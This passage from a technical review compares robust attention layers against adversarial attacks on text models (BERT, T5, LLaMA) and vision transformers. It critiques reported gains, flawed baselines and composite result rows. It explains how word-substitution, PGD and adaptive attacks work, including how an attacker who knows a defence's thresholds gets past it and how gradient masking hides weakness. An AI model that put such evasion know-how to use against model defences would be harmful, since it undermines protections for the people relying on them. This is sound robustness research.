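| Small (44 million parameters), ordinary | 34.08 | 41.57 | 46.38 | 60.94 |
| Small, QUEST | 33.97 | 41.52 | 46.30 | 61.06 |
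| Medium (90 million), ordinary | 28.85 | 36.23 | 40.87 | 55.01 |
| Medium, QUEST | 28.48 | 35.85 | 40.50 | 54.53 |
| Transformer-XL (151 million), ordinary | 23.59 | 29.63 | 33.39 | 44.17 |
| Transformer-XL, QUEST | 23.32 | 29.34 | 33.01 | 43.51 |

On clean text, the small ordinary model has a perplexity of 34.08, close to the earlier score of 34.29. On text swapped at the 2.5% rate that Nielsen and colleagues give, its perplexity is 46.38, much lower than the earlier 74.56. This is better than the published score of every robust method at this size, including the version with random weights. Doubling the swap rate raises the model's perplexity to only 60.94. By extrapolation, it would reach 74.56 at a rate of nearly 7%.

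One explanation is that Han and colleagues used a harsher attack. They describe the substitutions as random but also mention a greedy search, which would pick the most harmful words. Their own comparison would still be valid, since all their models faced the same attack. But if Nielsen and colleagues tested Elliptical Attention with milder, random swaps, their comparison would be unfair, and Elliptical Attention's score of 52.59 would be worse than an ordinary transformer's under the same conditions.

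The other explanation is that the original scores for the unprotected models were wrong, which the mismatch between loss and perplexity makes more plausible. In that case, most of the reported benefit could disappear. Running RKDE, SPKDE and median-of-means attention alongside an ordinary model at a fixed swap rate would show which explanation is right, but Govindarajan and colleagues reran only the ordinary model and variants that normalise queries or keys.

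Normalisation alone is unlikely to explain RKDE attention's 19-point advantage on swapped text. RKDE attention kept 91% of its advantage when the Huber threshold was too high to discount much, and its normalised keys were one possible reason for this. But in the rerun, normalising the keys improves the small model by less than 0.1 at a swap rate of 2.5%. In the medium model, normalising the queries, the keys or both changes the score by less than 0.4.

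### Misspellings and synonyms

Hou and colleagues tested ProAttention on classifiers, with four standard attacks. Each looks for the words that matter most to the classifier's answer and alters them:

- DeepWordBug makes typing errors by swapping, replacing, deleting or inserting characters.
- PWWS replaces words with synonyms, in an order that depends on each word's importance and on how much the replacement changes the predicted probability.
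- TextFooler also uses synonyms, but requires the new word and the whole sentence to stay close in meaning to the original.
- TextBugger mixes both kinds of change and also uses characters that look alike.

A text counts as correct under attack only if the classifier labels it correctly before the attack and the attack fails. The next table gives accuracy in percent on AG News. The ProAttention rows use MCP.

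| Model | Clean | TextFooler | TextBugger | DeepWordBug | PWWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 94.2 | 19.7 | 31.7 | 37.5 | 43.1 |
| BERT with ProAttention | 93.2 | 39.2 | 48.3 | 51.8 | 56.2 |
| BERT with adversarial training | 94.1 | 42.1 | 56.1 | 42.4 | 62.6 |
| BERT with both | 94.0 | 56.8 | 60.7 | 61.0 | 68.8 |
| RoBERTa | 93.4 | 13.0 | 32.5 | 41.2 | 34.0 |
| RoBERTa with ProAttention | 93.7 | 24.4 | 34.3 | 45.5 | 39.4 |
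| ALBERT | 93.0 | 20.6 | 26.1 | 38.9 | 35.9 |
| ALBERT with ProAttention | 93.8 | 48.9 | 41.8 | 59.5 | 63.1 |

ProAttention roughly doubles BERT's accuracy under TextFooler without further training. Adversarial training, which adds attacked examples to the training data, does better against three of the four attacks. But the comparison favors it because Hou and colleagues trained a separate model for each attack, on 1,000 new examples of that attack per epoch, and then tested the model against the same attack.

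ProAttention and adversarial training seem to prevent largely different errors. Under TextFooler, ProAttention alone adds 19.5 percentage points of accuracy, adversarial training alone adds 22.4, and the two together add 37.1. Some of these figures are probably a little high, because Hou and colleagues apparently chose the training epoch by the same accuracy they report. For the other three attacks, the scores with adversarial training match the best epoch in the paper's training curves.

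The gains vary by model. ALBERT gains between 16 and 28 points, but RoBERTa gains 11.4 under TextFooler and only 1.8 under TextBugger. Even with 1,000 test articles, a 1.8-point difference could be due to chance. ALBERT may gain so much because all its layers share the same parameters. This could make the distances between values and outputs vary less from layer to layer, in which case a single threshold would suit ALBERT better than BERT or RoBERTa.

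On the IMDB film reviews, the ranking of the methods changes from attack to attack.

| Model | Clean | TextFooler | TextBugger | DeepWordBug | PWWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 92.3 | 11.8 | 11.3 | 32.8 | 26.4 |
| With ProAttention, Huber | 93.0 | 24.8 | 13.4 | 36.9 | 31.5 |
| With ProAttention, MCP | 93.5 | 22.1 | 44.6 | 55.5 | 56.3 |
| With adversarial training | 93.2 | 33.6 | 31.8 | 37.7 | 28.7 |
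| With MCP and adversarial training | 93.6 | 42.0 | 55.3 | 60.8 | 61.0 |

MCP beats adversarial training on three of the four attacks, but does slightly worse than Huber's loss under TextFooler. The MCP row combines results from different numbers of reweighting rounds: five for TextFooler and TextBugger, four for PWWS and three for DeepWordBug. This does not make the method look better overall, since five rounds would have given 63.3% under DeepWordBug.

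The third task is textual entailment on RTE, a collection of sentence pairs. ProAttention raises DistilBERT's accuracy from 7.9% to 28.2% under TextFooler, from 3.6% to 14.4% under TextBugger, from 18.4% to 33.6% under DeepWordBug and from 12.3% to 24.2% under PWWS. The relative gains are large, but every score is still far below the 50% that guessing would give on unaltered pairs.

### How close and how many the altered words are

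ProAttention relies on altered words producing distant values, so it should help less when an attacker has to choose closer synonyms. Hou and colleagues tested this with ALBERT on AG News by varying the minimum cosine similarity between a word and its replacement in the TextFooler attack. ProAttention raised accuracy from 20.6% to 48.9% at a minimum of 0.5, from 40.1% to 61.6% at 0.7, and from 79.0% to 82.7% at 0.9.

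Part of the decline occurs because a restricted attack does less harm. ProAttention prevents 38% of the accuracy loss at a similarity threshold of 0.5, 39% at 0.7 and 21% at 0.9. Its relative benefit therefore holds for moderately close synonyms but weakens for very close ones, which fits the idea that the method works through distance.

A second experiment limited the share of words that TextFooler could alter.

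| Largest share of words altered | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALBERT | 64.7% | 49.4% | 34.5% | 25.7% | 20.6% |
| ALBERT with ProAttention | 67.6% | 54.2% | 49.7% | 48.9% | 48.9% |

ProAttention's advantage is 3 points when the attacker may alter a tenth of the words and 28 points when there is no limit, although robust estimators usually cope best with a few outliers. The order in which TextFooler changes words may explain this. It starts with the words that matter most, and if those receive most of the attention, ProAttention can do little about them. Later changes affect words with less attention, which together shift an ordinary average but not a robust one.

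The same pattern appears in T5. Hou and colleagues asked it to judge the sentiment of film-review sentences from the SST-2 dataset and used TextFooler to alter the instruction rather than the sentence. The table shows accuracy by the number of altered words.

| Attention in T5 | 0 words | 3 words | 6 words | 9 words | 12 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.1% | 73.3% | 47.5% | 36.6% | 29.7% |
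| Absolute loss | 90.1% | 67.3% | 54.5% | 46.5% | 39.6% |
| Huber, $\delta=3$ | 95.0% | 64.4% | 52.5% | 43.6% | 31.7% |
| MCP, $\gamma=3$, four rounds | 87.1% | 71.3% | 64.4% | 63.3% | 61.4% |
| Huber-MCP | 89.1% | 62.4% | 55.4% | 55.4% | 54.5% |

No robust version beats the ordinary model when three words are altered, but with twelve altered words MCP is right about twice as often as the ordinary model. With only about 100 test sentences, a 2-point gap could easily be chance, but a 32-point gap is far beyond it. Four rounds worked best of the settings tried, while three, five or six rounds gave 53.5% to 54.5% accuracy at twelve words. If all the sentences share one altered instruction, the results are less certain because the experiment tests only that instruction, however many sentences follow it.

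In the same kind of test on LLaMA, where MCP and absolute loss reduce accuracy too much, Huber-MCP is slightly ahead under TextFooler and clearly ahead under DeepWordBug. Plain Huber loss is far ahead under TextBugger. Hou and colleagues report overall improvements of 17.8% for LLaMA and 24.8% for T5. The T5 figure equals the gap between Huber-MCP and the ordinary model when twelve words are altered, so both figures are probably percentage-point differences under a heavy attack, and neither measures the effect of one or two typing errors.

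LLaMA dates from 2023 and is small by current standards, and the more recent comparison by Govindarajan and colleagues covers models only up to 151 million parameters. The best loss already differs between BERT, T5 and LLaMA, so it would be risky to assume that any of these settings carries over to the language models of 2026.

### Rare but informative words

A method that discounts unusual tokens might also discount names, technical terms and other rare words that carry much of a text's meaning. Han and colleagues consider it a strength that median-of-means attention filters out infrequent words, because this removes the swapped words in their test. On clean text, the same filtering could remove a name that the model needs later.

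RKDE attention could still predict rare words worse despite its better clean perplexity, because frequent words dominate the average. Suppose that 2% of the words to be predicted are rare, and that a robust layer raises the loss on them by 1, which cuts the probability of the correct word to little more than a third of its former value. If the layer also lowers the loss on all other words by 0.08, perplexity would fall from 34.29 to about 32.3, almost exactly the improvement that Han and colleagues measured.

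A direct test would group the predicted words by how often they occur in the training data. It would also measure the loss on the second mention of a rare name separately, because the name is then already in the context and the model only has to attend to it. If robust attention down-weights the first mention, the loss on the second should rise. The perplexities reported above are averages over all words, so they cannot show this.

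It is also hard to judge from how unusual a word is whether a model can do without it. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) gives an example using GPT-2, which assigns a perplexity of 137 to "This film is good", 237 to "This film is bad" and 1,045 to "This film is goodd". The typing error preserves the meaning but raises perplexity far more than replacing "good" with "bad", which reverses the meaning. RKDE attention and ProAttention measure distance rather than perplexity. But if words that raise perplexity also tend to have distant keys or values, these methods would discount "goodd" more than "bad", even though "goodd" is the only positive word in the misspelled review.

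The classification results offer indirect evidence that down-weighting outliers hurts accuracy more when a task depends on single words. On AG News, ProAttention with MCP changes clean accuracy by at most one point in every model. Many words in a news article point to its topic, so a classifier can lose a few and still identify it. In RTE, a single name or negation can decide whether one sentence implies another, and DistilBERT's clean accuracy falls from 62.5% to 56.0% at the threshold that best resists TextFooler.

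This result is consistent with the layer discarding decisive words, but the later layers might also handle changed averages poorly. Testing sentence pairs that differ only in a name or a negation could separate the two explanations. If the layer discards decisive words, its errors should be concentrated in those pairs.

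## Results on corrupted and attacked images

Robust attention assumes that a few bad tokens are mixed in with many good ones. Text attacks usually fit this assumption because they alter only some words, but most image tests don't, because they alter every patch slightly. Robust attention still improves accuracy on altered images in most published results, though some of the largest improvements come from comparison with a doubtful baseline or from combining the best results of several settings.

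### Corruptions, natural shifts and attacks

Common corruptions are damage that a camera or the weather might cause. The benchmark ImageNet-C applies 15 kinds, including noise, blur and fog, to ImageNet's test photographs at five levels of severity. The usual score is the mean corruption error (mCE), which compares a model with AlexNet, a network from 2012. If $E_{s,c}$ is the model's error rate on corruption $c$ at severity $s$, then

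$$\text{mCE} = \frac{100}{15}\sum_{c=1}^{15}\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}.$$

The mCE measures a model's errors relative to AlexNet's, so a model that makes half as many errors as AlexNet on every corruption has an mCE of 50. This makes it different from an error rate. For example, the baseline transformer of Teo and Nguyen misclassifies 58.55% of the ImageNet-C images and has an mCE of 74.75.

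Natural-shift test sets contain real pictures that differ from the training photographs. ImageNet-A contains photographs that other classifiers got wrong, ImageNet-R contains artistic renditions, and ImageNet-Sketch contains black-and-white sketches.

Adversarial perturbations are changes computed to cause errors. The budget $\epsilon$ is the largest change allowed to any pixel value, so on a scale from 0 to 1, $\epsilon = 1/255$ is a single brightness step in an ordinary image file. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes how the model's loss $L$ depends on the image $x$ and moves every pixel by the full budget in the harmful direction:

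$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L).$$

PGD repeats this in smaller steps and, if a pixel has changed by more than the allowed limit, brings it back within that limit. SPSA uses only the model's output scores.

### Reweighting keys on ImageNet

Han and colleagues trained small vision transformers with 5.7 million parameters. The table gives accuracy in percent and mean corruption error (mCE), where lower is better. The attacks use $\epsilon = 1/255$.

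| Attention | Clean | FGSM | PGD | SPSA | mCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 72.23 | 52.61 | 41.84 | 48.34 | 71.14 |
| RKDE, Huber | 72.83 | 55.83 | 44.15 | 52.42 | 68.69 |
| SPKDE | 73.22 | 56.03 | 44.51 | 52.64 | 68.34 |
| Median-of-means | 71.94 | 55.76 | 43.78 | 49.38 | 69.11 |
| Position scaling from RVT | 74.37 | 53.67 | 43.39 | 51.43 | 68.57 |

SPKDE attention does best under all three attacks, with gains of 2.7 to 4.3 percentage points over ordinary attention, and its mCE is about 4% lower than ordinary attention's. But the order of the robust methods on ImageNet-C is uncertain. In the paper's sweeps, at the settings chosen for the main results, SPKDE attention classifies 44.76% of the ImageNet-C images correctly and RKDE attention 45.58%. Both results can be right because mCE weights the corruptions differently from plain accuracy, but SPKDE's lead of 0.35 in mCE is weak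 evidence that it handles these corruptions better.

The last row uses one part of RVT, an architecture designed for robustness. *Towards Robust Vision Transformer* (Mao, Qi and colleagues, 2021) tested the parts of a vision transformer one by one and combined the most robust choices into RVT. Han and colleagues took only the part that multiplies each attention score by a learned factor for that pair of positions. SPKDE attention performs about as well as this partial version, with an mCE of 68.34 against 68.57. The smallest complete RVT, with 8.6 million parameters, has a clean accuracy of 78.4% and an mCE of 58.2, about ten points better than SPKDE attention.

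Position scaling also contributes little to RVT, raising accuracy under FGSM by at most 0.6 points in Mao and colleagues' tests. Two changes outside the attention formula helped much more in a small transformer with a starting accuracy of 22.3%. Averaging the outputs of all patches, instead of reading the answer from one special token, raised accuracy to 28.4%. Mixing neighbouring patches in the feedforward layers raised it to 31.9%.

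Median-of-means attention resists FGSM and PGD attacks about as well as RKDE attention, but it scores 0.3 points lower than ordinary attention on clean images and slightly lower on ImageNet-Sketch (36.92% against 37.13%). The method discards part of the image for every query, which may hurt it on sketches because the lines that identify the object may cover only a few patches.

### A baseline that does not match

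Han and colleagues report their largest gains on natural shifts, but the unprotected model's scores there look wrong. Mao and colleagues tested a transformer with the same number of parameters as that model, the same clean accuracy to the nearest tenth of a point, and nearly the same mCE (71.1 and 71.14). The two models should therefore score similarly on natural shifts, but they don't. The table gives accuracy in percent, with Han and colleagues' ImageNet-R error rates converted to accuracies.

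| Test | Ordinary (Mao and colleagues) | Ordinary (Han and colleagues) | SPKDE | Median-of-means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 72.2 | 72.23 | 73.22 | 71.94 |
| ImageNet-A | 7.3 | 0.18 | 8.29 | 2.29 |
| ImageNet-R | 32.6 | 3.11 | 38.61 | 23.56 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 20.2 | 37.13 | 50.13 | 36.92 |
| FGSM, 1/255 | 22.3 | 52.61 | 56.03 | 55.76 |
| PGD, 1/255 | 6.2 | 41.84 | 44.51 | 43.78 |

Other measurements support Mao and colleagues' results on ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R. Govindarajan and colleagues measured 8.2% on ImageNet-A for an ordinary transformer of the same size. Teo and Nguyen's baseline scored 6.51% on ImageNet-A and 28.98% on ImageNet-R.

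Measured against Mao and colleagues' baseline, SPKDE attention gains about 1 point on ImageNet-A instead of 8, and 6 points on ImageNet-R instead of 35. Median-of-means attention does worse than standard attention on both. These corrected gains are rough, because whatever lowered the original baseline may also have affected the robust models. Still, the method should produce only small gains here, because the patches in a painting of a dog, for example, are consistent with one another, so there isn't a small set of outliers to down-weight.

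The mismatch is reversed on ImageNet-Sketch, where Han and colleagues' unprotected model scores 37.13%, higher than every model in Mao and colleagues' comparison, including one with 91.8 million parameters that scores 36.0%. Han and colleagues may have counted an answer as correct if the right class was among the model's top five predictions.

The attacks differ as well. FGSM has no setting other than the budget, which both papers give as 1/255, yet accuracy is 52.61% in Han and colleagues' paper and 22.3% in Mao and colleagues'. One possible cause is that Han and colleagues applied the budget after rescaling the pixel values. Image classifiers usually divide these values by about 0.22 first, and a change of 1/255 after that step is less than a quarter as large in the original image. Too few PGD steps can't explain the higher accuracy, because Han and colleagues used 20 steps and Mao and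 colleagues used 5. Govindarajan and colleagues followed Han and colleagues' experimental setup and got 54.23% under FGSM and 43.65% under PGD for an ordinary model. The baseline results under attack are therefore reproducible, but the attack appears to be mild.

ImageNet-O tests whether a classifier can recognise objects that belong to none of its classes. Scores are the area under a precision–recall curve, so higher is better. Han and colleagues' baseline looks sound here, since its score of 18.31 is close to Teo and Nguyen's 17.43. SPKDE attention reaches 28.42 and median-of-means attention 28.08. These improvements are the most credible of Han and colleagues' large gains outside the attack tests.

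### Elliptical Attention, QUEST and cleaned keys

Nielsen and colleagues reused Han and colleagues' figures for images as well as text, but one row seems to be wrong. They report 52.25% under FGSM and 41.38% under PGD for the robust density model, which they call DeiT-KDE, slightly below the unprotected model. Han and colleagues report 55.83% and 44.15% for RKDE attention. Five of the eight numbers in the DeiT-KDE row match their results for FourierFormer with median-of-means. By Han and colleagues' figures, RKDE attention beats Elliptical Attention under FGSM, where Elliptical Attention scores 54.64%, but trails it under PGD (44.96%) and SPSA (56.55%).

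Govindarajan and colleagues trained Elliptical Attention again, alongside ordinary attention and their own QUEST, which normalises the keys. The last column uses AutoAttack, which combines four attacks.

| Attention | Clean | FGSM | PGD | SPSA | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 72.50 | 54.23 | 43.65 | 47.17 | 26.57 |
| Elliptical | 71.53 | 55.96 | 46.30 | 57.96 | 27.35 |
| QUEST | 73.33 | 56.90 | 45.26 | 50.70 | 27.29 |
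| Elliptical with QUEST | 72.48 | 56.39 | 47.25 | 59.15 | 28.54 |

In the rerun, Elliptical Attention again improved accuracy under attack, but this time it lowered clean accuracy by a point. The gain depended heavily on the attack, at 10.8 points under SPSA but only 0.8 under AutoAttack, the strongest of the four. Nielsen and colleagues' own tests show the same pattern, with gains of 8.2 points under SPSA and 1.4 under AutoAttack.

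QUEST doesn't test whether a token is an outlier, but its gains are close to those of RKDE attention with Huber's loss. QUEST adds 2.7, 1.6 and 3.5 points under FGSM, PGD and SPSA, while RKDE attention adds 3.2, 2.3 and 4.1. Both methods normalise their keys, which could explain much of RKDE attention's benefit on images. But when RKDE attention is run at $a = 1$, which nearly switches off the reweighting, accuracy under all three attacks is within half a point of the ordinary model's, which suggests that normalisation alone adds little. Clean accuracy at that setting is two points below the ordinary model's, which may hide some benefit from normalisation.

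On ImageNet-C, QUEST lowers the small model's corruption score from 55.7 to 55.0. These scores are probably plain error rates despite the label MCE, because in Teo and Nguyen's results an mCE of 71 would correspond to an error rate of about 56%. For larger models trained with a better recipe, QUEST lowers the score from 36.5 to 35.7 for Base and from 32.5 to 32.3 for Large. Size and training recipe matter far more on this benchmark than whether the model uses QUEST.

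Teo and Nguyen's method, which separates large errors from the keys, mostly makes the classifier slightly more accurate, with similar gains on clean images and harder test sets. With six rounds in the first layer, accuracy rises by 1.05 points on clean images (from 70.44% to 71.49%), 1.00 on images with added noise, 1.05 on ImageNet-R and 1.31 on ImageNet-C. The gain is clearly larger only under FGSM, where accuracy at the largest budget tested rises from 23.38% to 27.22%. Running two rounds in every layer raises this to 29.20%, but accuracy under PGD at its largest budget is still only 6.12%, compared with 4.98% for the baseline.

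### ProAttention and a composite row

Hou and colleagues report much larger gains from inserting ProAttention with the MCP loss into a vision transformer for CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. In their main table, this raises accuracy under PGD from 34.61% to 77.39% at a budget of 1/255, from 1.83% to 48.11% at 4/255, and from 0.26% to 33.40% at 8/255. Accuracy on clean images falls slightly, from 98.74% to 98.40%.

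Each of the four numbers in the protected row is the best result in its column among the MCP settings. Each comes from a different setting, so no single model in the published sweep achieves all four. The next table gives the results for individual settings.

| Rounds | Threshold $\gamma$ | Clean | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 98.74 | 34.61 | 1.83 | 0.26 |
| 3 | 2 | 98.40 | 56.41 | 6.19 | 2.95 |
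| 3 | 3 | 97.97 | 67.07 | 10.83 | 5.80 |
| 1 | 4 | 98.07 | 26.16 | 2.43 | 1.03 |
| 3 | 4 | 95.79 | 65.15 | 12.65 | 6.47 |
| 6 | 4 | 92.56 | 77.39 | 43.34 | 28.94 |
| 8 | 4 | 91.36 | 76.16 | 47.22 | 33.40 |
| 9 | 4 | 90.76 | 75.56 | 48.11 | 33.17 |

The setting with 98.40% clean accuracy keeps only 6.19% accuracy at a budget of 4/255, not 48.11%. Six rounds with $\gamma = 4$ substantially resist attacks at every budget, but they raise the error rate on clean images almost sixfold, from 1.26% to 7.44%. At the smallest budget, three rounds with $\gamma = 3$ look like a good compromise because they almost double accuracy under attack and lower clean accuracy by less than a percentage point.

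The number of rounds matters even more for images than for text. One round with $\gamma = 4$ lowers accuracy at 1/255 from 34.61% to 26.16%, whereas the first round helped in BERT. Huber's loss with three rounds gives almost no protection from PGD on CIFAR-10, where accuracy is between 28.38% and 34.98% at the smallest budget.

The results of the threshold sweep are also hard to explain from the formula. As $\gamma$ grows, MCP approaches absolute loss, which has a clean accuracy of 98.46% in Hou and colleagues' main FGSM results. But with three rounds of MCP, clean accuracy falls from 98.40% at $\gamma = 2$ to 92.77% at $\gamma = 5$ before recovering slightly. The lowest threshold should reject the most patches, yet it reduces clean accuracy the least. The code may handle a query with no surviving patches differently from the published pseudocode, as some of the text results also suggested.

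The main FGSM results also combine different settings, but a single setting nearly reproduces them. Five rounds with $\gamma = 3$ give 97.75% accuracy on clean images and 75.85%, 60.08% and 53.29% at the three attack budgets, compared with 60.43%, 39.04% and 35.05% for the unprotected model. The published PGD sweep has no results for more than three rounds at this threshold, so it doesn't show whether the same model would also resist PGD, the stronger attack.

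On ImageNet, Hou and colleagues report the following accuracies under PGD.

| Attention | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90.7 | 30.2 | 4.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| ProAttention, absolute loss | 89.1 | 47.6 | 31.6 | 14.2 | 5.4 |
| ProAttention, Huber | 90.6 | 51.6 | 32.7 | 15.1 | 4.3 |
| ProAttention, MCP | 88.6 | 65.6 | 49.1 | 23.1 | 13.0 |

Here even Huber's loss adds 21 points at the smallest budget, although it added almost nothing on CIFAR-10. These rows may combine settings, since the paper's sweeps cover only CIFAR-10. Clean accuracy is 90.7%, well above the 84.1% of the best model in Govindarajan and colleagues' tests, which suggests that Hou and colleagues used a subset of the images or classes. The gains are still far larger than those from reweighting keys, and larger than one would expect from a method that discounts a few distant tokens,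 so it matters a great deal whether PGD searched effectively against the reweighted layer.

### Fog and five kinds of attention

Tamayo-Rousseau and colleagues compared softmax, sigmoid, linear, cosine and doubly stochastic attention in vision transformers on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Imagenette, a ten-class set of larger images. They first tried Gaussian noise, but it hardly separated the five types, so they switched to artificial fog, which they added to the training images, the test images or both.

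They conclude that doubly stochastic attention, which makes every token receive the same total attention, is the most robust. Their main measure is relative accuracy, which is a model's accuracy with fog divided by its accuracy without fog. When only the training images or both the training and test images were foggy, doubly stochastic attention's relative accuracy was 0.1 to 3.8 percentage points higher than the next best type's. The next table shows the absolute accuracies in percent.

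| Dataset | Attention | No fog | Training only | Test only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Softmax | 88.6 | 81.0 | 67.0 | 81.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | Doubly stochastic | 88.0 | 81.0 | 67.2 | 84.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | Softmax | 65 | 49 | 33.5 | 52 |
| CIFAR-100 | Doubly stochastic | 59.2 | 46 | 29 | 48.5 |
| Imagenette | Softmax | 77 | 70 | 63 | 73 |
| Imagenette | Doubly stochastic | 75.3 | 68.5 | 63.5 | 75.2 |

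Relative accuracy favours a model with lower accuracy on clean images. On CIFAR-100, doubly stochastic attention keeps 81.9% of its accuracy when the training and test images are both foggy, and softmax keeps 80.0%, but softmax still classifies more images correctly in every condition. The largest leads in relative accuracy also occur when training and test images share the same fog, so they don't show how well a model handles corruption it wasn't trained on.

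The setup with fog only in the test images is the closest match to the other experiments. In that setup, doubly stochastic attention leads by 2.5 points of relative accuracy on Imagenette and by 0.1 on CIFAR-10, but trails cosine attention by 2.6 on CIFAR-100. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, so chance alone could produce a difference of half a point. At least one other figure is suspect, because linear attention trained on foggy CIFAR-10 images scores 1%, while guessing among ten classes would give 10%.

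### When every patch is slightly wrong

Fog, blur and PGD attacks affect nearly the whole image. A standard ImageNet transformer divides the image into 196 patches, and all of them can be corrupted at once, whereas breakdown points assume that only a fraction are. How much a robust average can still help depends on how the corruption changes the value vectors.

If a corruption shifts every value by the same vector $u$, the ordinary output also shifts by $u$, so the distance between each value and the output stays the same. ProAttention therefore gives each patch the same weight as before and does not reduce the error. RKDE attention has the same limitation, because a common shift of all keys and values leaves the distances between them unchanged. Fog is probably the corruption closest to this case, since it adds a pale haze across the whole image.

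Independent noise in each patch changes all the distances by about the same amount, so no patch stands out. For example, if values with 64 entries lie 2 away from the output, noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 in each entry raises a typical distance to $\sqrt{4 + 64\times0.09} = 3.1$. Stronger noise would push nearly every patch beyond MCP's threshold. Ordinary averaging already reduces such noise well. If 196 patches have equal attention weights, averaging divides the noise by $\sqrt{196} = 14$, and discarding patches would make the result less precise.

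Teo and Nguyen contrast the few large errors that their method targets with the small Gaussian noise that ordinary principal component analysis assumes. An attack with a budget of 1/255 is much more like small noise, at least in the pixels. The results on ImageNet-C fit this account. SPKDE attention, QUEST, and Teo and Nguyen's method each improve the corruption score by 4% or less. Nielsen and colleagues found roughly no gain on ImageNet-C for Elliptical Attention, which they say is not meant for heavy corruption.

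Hou and colleagues' results under PGD are the exception, but they could still be compatible with the method's assumptions, because the budget limits changes to pixels, not to the vectors inside the network. An attack might move a few patches' values a long way and barely affect the others. Hou and colleagues measured distances between values and outputs in BERT, and making the same measurement for each patch of an attacked image would test this. Discounting patches would make sense if a minority of them accounted for most of the growth in distance, but if all the distances grew alike, the improvement would need another explanation.

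Robust attention should be better suited to attacks that change a few patches without limit, like a sticker on a road sign. Govindarajan and colleagues show one similar example, a picture of macaws with noise over the upper part. The ordinary model, which had concentrated on the birds there, now labels the picture "spoonbill", while QUEST, which had spread its attention over all the birds, still labels it correctly. A full experiment would increase the number of altered patches step by step. If ProAttention works as its derivation suggests, its accuracy should stay fairly steady while the altered patches have well under half of the attention weight, and then fall sharply.

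## Attacks aimed at the reweighting itself

If a model keeps 77% of its accuracy under PGD, either it resists small changes or PGD searched badly. The number alone doesn't show which. The tests described so far also differ in how much the attacker exploits the defence.

| Kind of attack | How the attacker finds the altered input | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Applies the same change whatever the model | Fog, swapping words for "AAA" |
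| Transferred | Computes the change on one model and tries it on another | The first jailbreak test below |
| Query-based | Submits inputs to the defended model and uses its answers | TextFooler, SPSA |
| Adaptive | Studies the defence and designs an attack on the defended model | The re-evaluation of graph defences below |

PGD run directly on a defended model falls between the last two kinds because it uses that model's exact gradients but is not designed around the defence.

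Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023), in *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, point out that an attack gives only an upper bound on robustness, because the worst allowed input might do more damage than any input the attacker found. The strongest attack therefore gives the tightest bound. An attack described as adaptive may still be too weak to be informative. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, re-examined thirteen published defences, nearly all of which their designers had already tested with adaptive attacks, and substantially lowered the accuracy of all thirteen.

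The five-value example shows how much the kind of attack matters. Suppose an attacker can set the fifth value anywhere from 1 to 10, while the other four stay at 1, 1.2, 0.8 and 1. Against ordinary attention with equal weights, the attacker's best choice is 10, which moves the output from 1 to 2.8. With the Huber-MCP loss at $\delta = 1$ and $\gamma = 4$, the layer rejects that value and the output returns to 1. An attack transferred from ordinary attention would therefore make the defence look perfect.

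An attacker who knew the thresholds would choose 2.25 instead. The output would then be 1.25, and the corrupted value would keep its full weight because it is exactly 1 away from the output. The robust layer still reduces the largest possible shift from 1.8 to 0.25, but the shift measured with the transferred attack would have been zero.

### Gradient masking

A defence masks gradients if it leaves the attacker without useful gradients even though harmful inputs still exist. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, found that seven of nine defences accepted at one conference relied on gradient masking. They broke six of the seven completely and the other partially. They attribute the masking to operations with missing or misleading gradients, randomness, and long chains of repeated computation, in which gradients can vanish or explode.

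Robust attention could disrupt the gradients that attacks rely on in three ways. The minimax concave penalty (MCP) gives a rejected token no gradient, and median-of-means attention draws its blocks at random. ProAttention with six rounds in each of a vision transformer's twelve layers forms a chain of 72 reweightings, over which gradients could vanish or explode.

In the example above, an attacker who starts with a fifth value of 1 and raises it in small steps will find 2.25, because the output rises until that point and falls beyond it. A single step of 6 instead takes the value to 7, which the layer rejects. After three rounds, the output there is exactly 1 and its gradient with respect to the fifth value is exactly zero, so a gradient attack with large steps stops there and misses the harmful value.

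One of the defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke also rejects values, keeping only the largest outputs of each layer and setting the rest to zero. Tiny changes to an image therefore make the loss jump. Its designers reported 50.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 for an adversarially trained version. Tramèr and colleagues reduced this to 0.16% by averaging the gradient over 20,000 random perturbations at each step, which smooths out the jumps. MCP's weight instead shrinks continuously to zero at the threshold, so ProAttention may not fail in the same way.

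Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs of masked gradients:

- A one-step attack does better than an attack with many steps.
- An attack without gradients does better than one with them.
- An attack with no limit on the change doesn't always succeed.
- Random search finds harmful inputs that gradient attacks miss.
- A larger budget doesn't make the attack more successful.

Researchers have since used the list of warning signs as a test that a defence can pass. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, argue that passing it doesn't rule out gradient masking, because some cases show none of the signs. A sign that does appear is still a reason to investigate further.

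### One step against seven

Hou and colleagues' published tables can be checked for the first sign. PGD takes seven steps to FGSM's one, so it should lower the model's accuracy more. The table gives the CIFAR-10 accuracy, in percent, of a vision transformer with MCP and $\gamma = 4$.

| Rounds | FGSM, 1/255 | PGD, 1/255 | FGSM, 4/255 | PGD, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.43 | 34.61 | 39.04 | 1.83 |
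| 1 | 52.82 | 26.16 | 38.12 | 2.43 |
| 2 | 55.49 | 39.04 | 43.19 | 3.85 |
| 3 | 67.03 | 65.15 | 53.60 | 12.65 |
| 4 | 72.71 | 74.72 | 58.49 | 27.17 |
| 5 | 74.35 | 76.75 | 59.03 | 37.56 |
| 6 | 76.01 | 77.39 | 59.21 | 43.34 |

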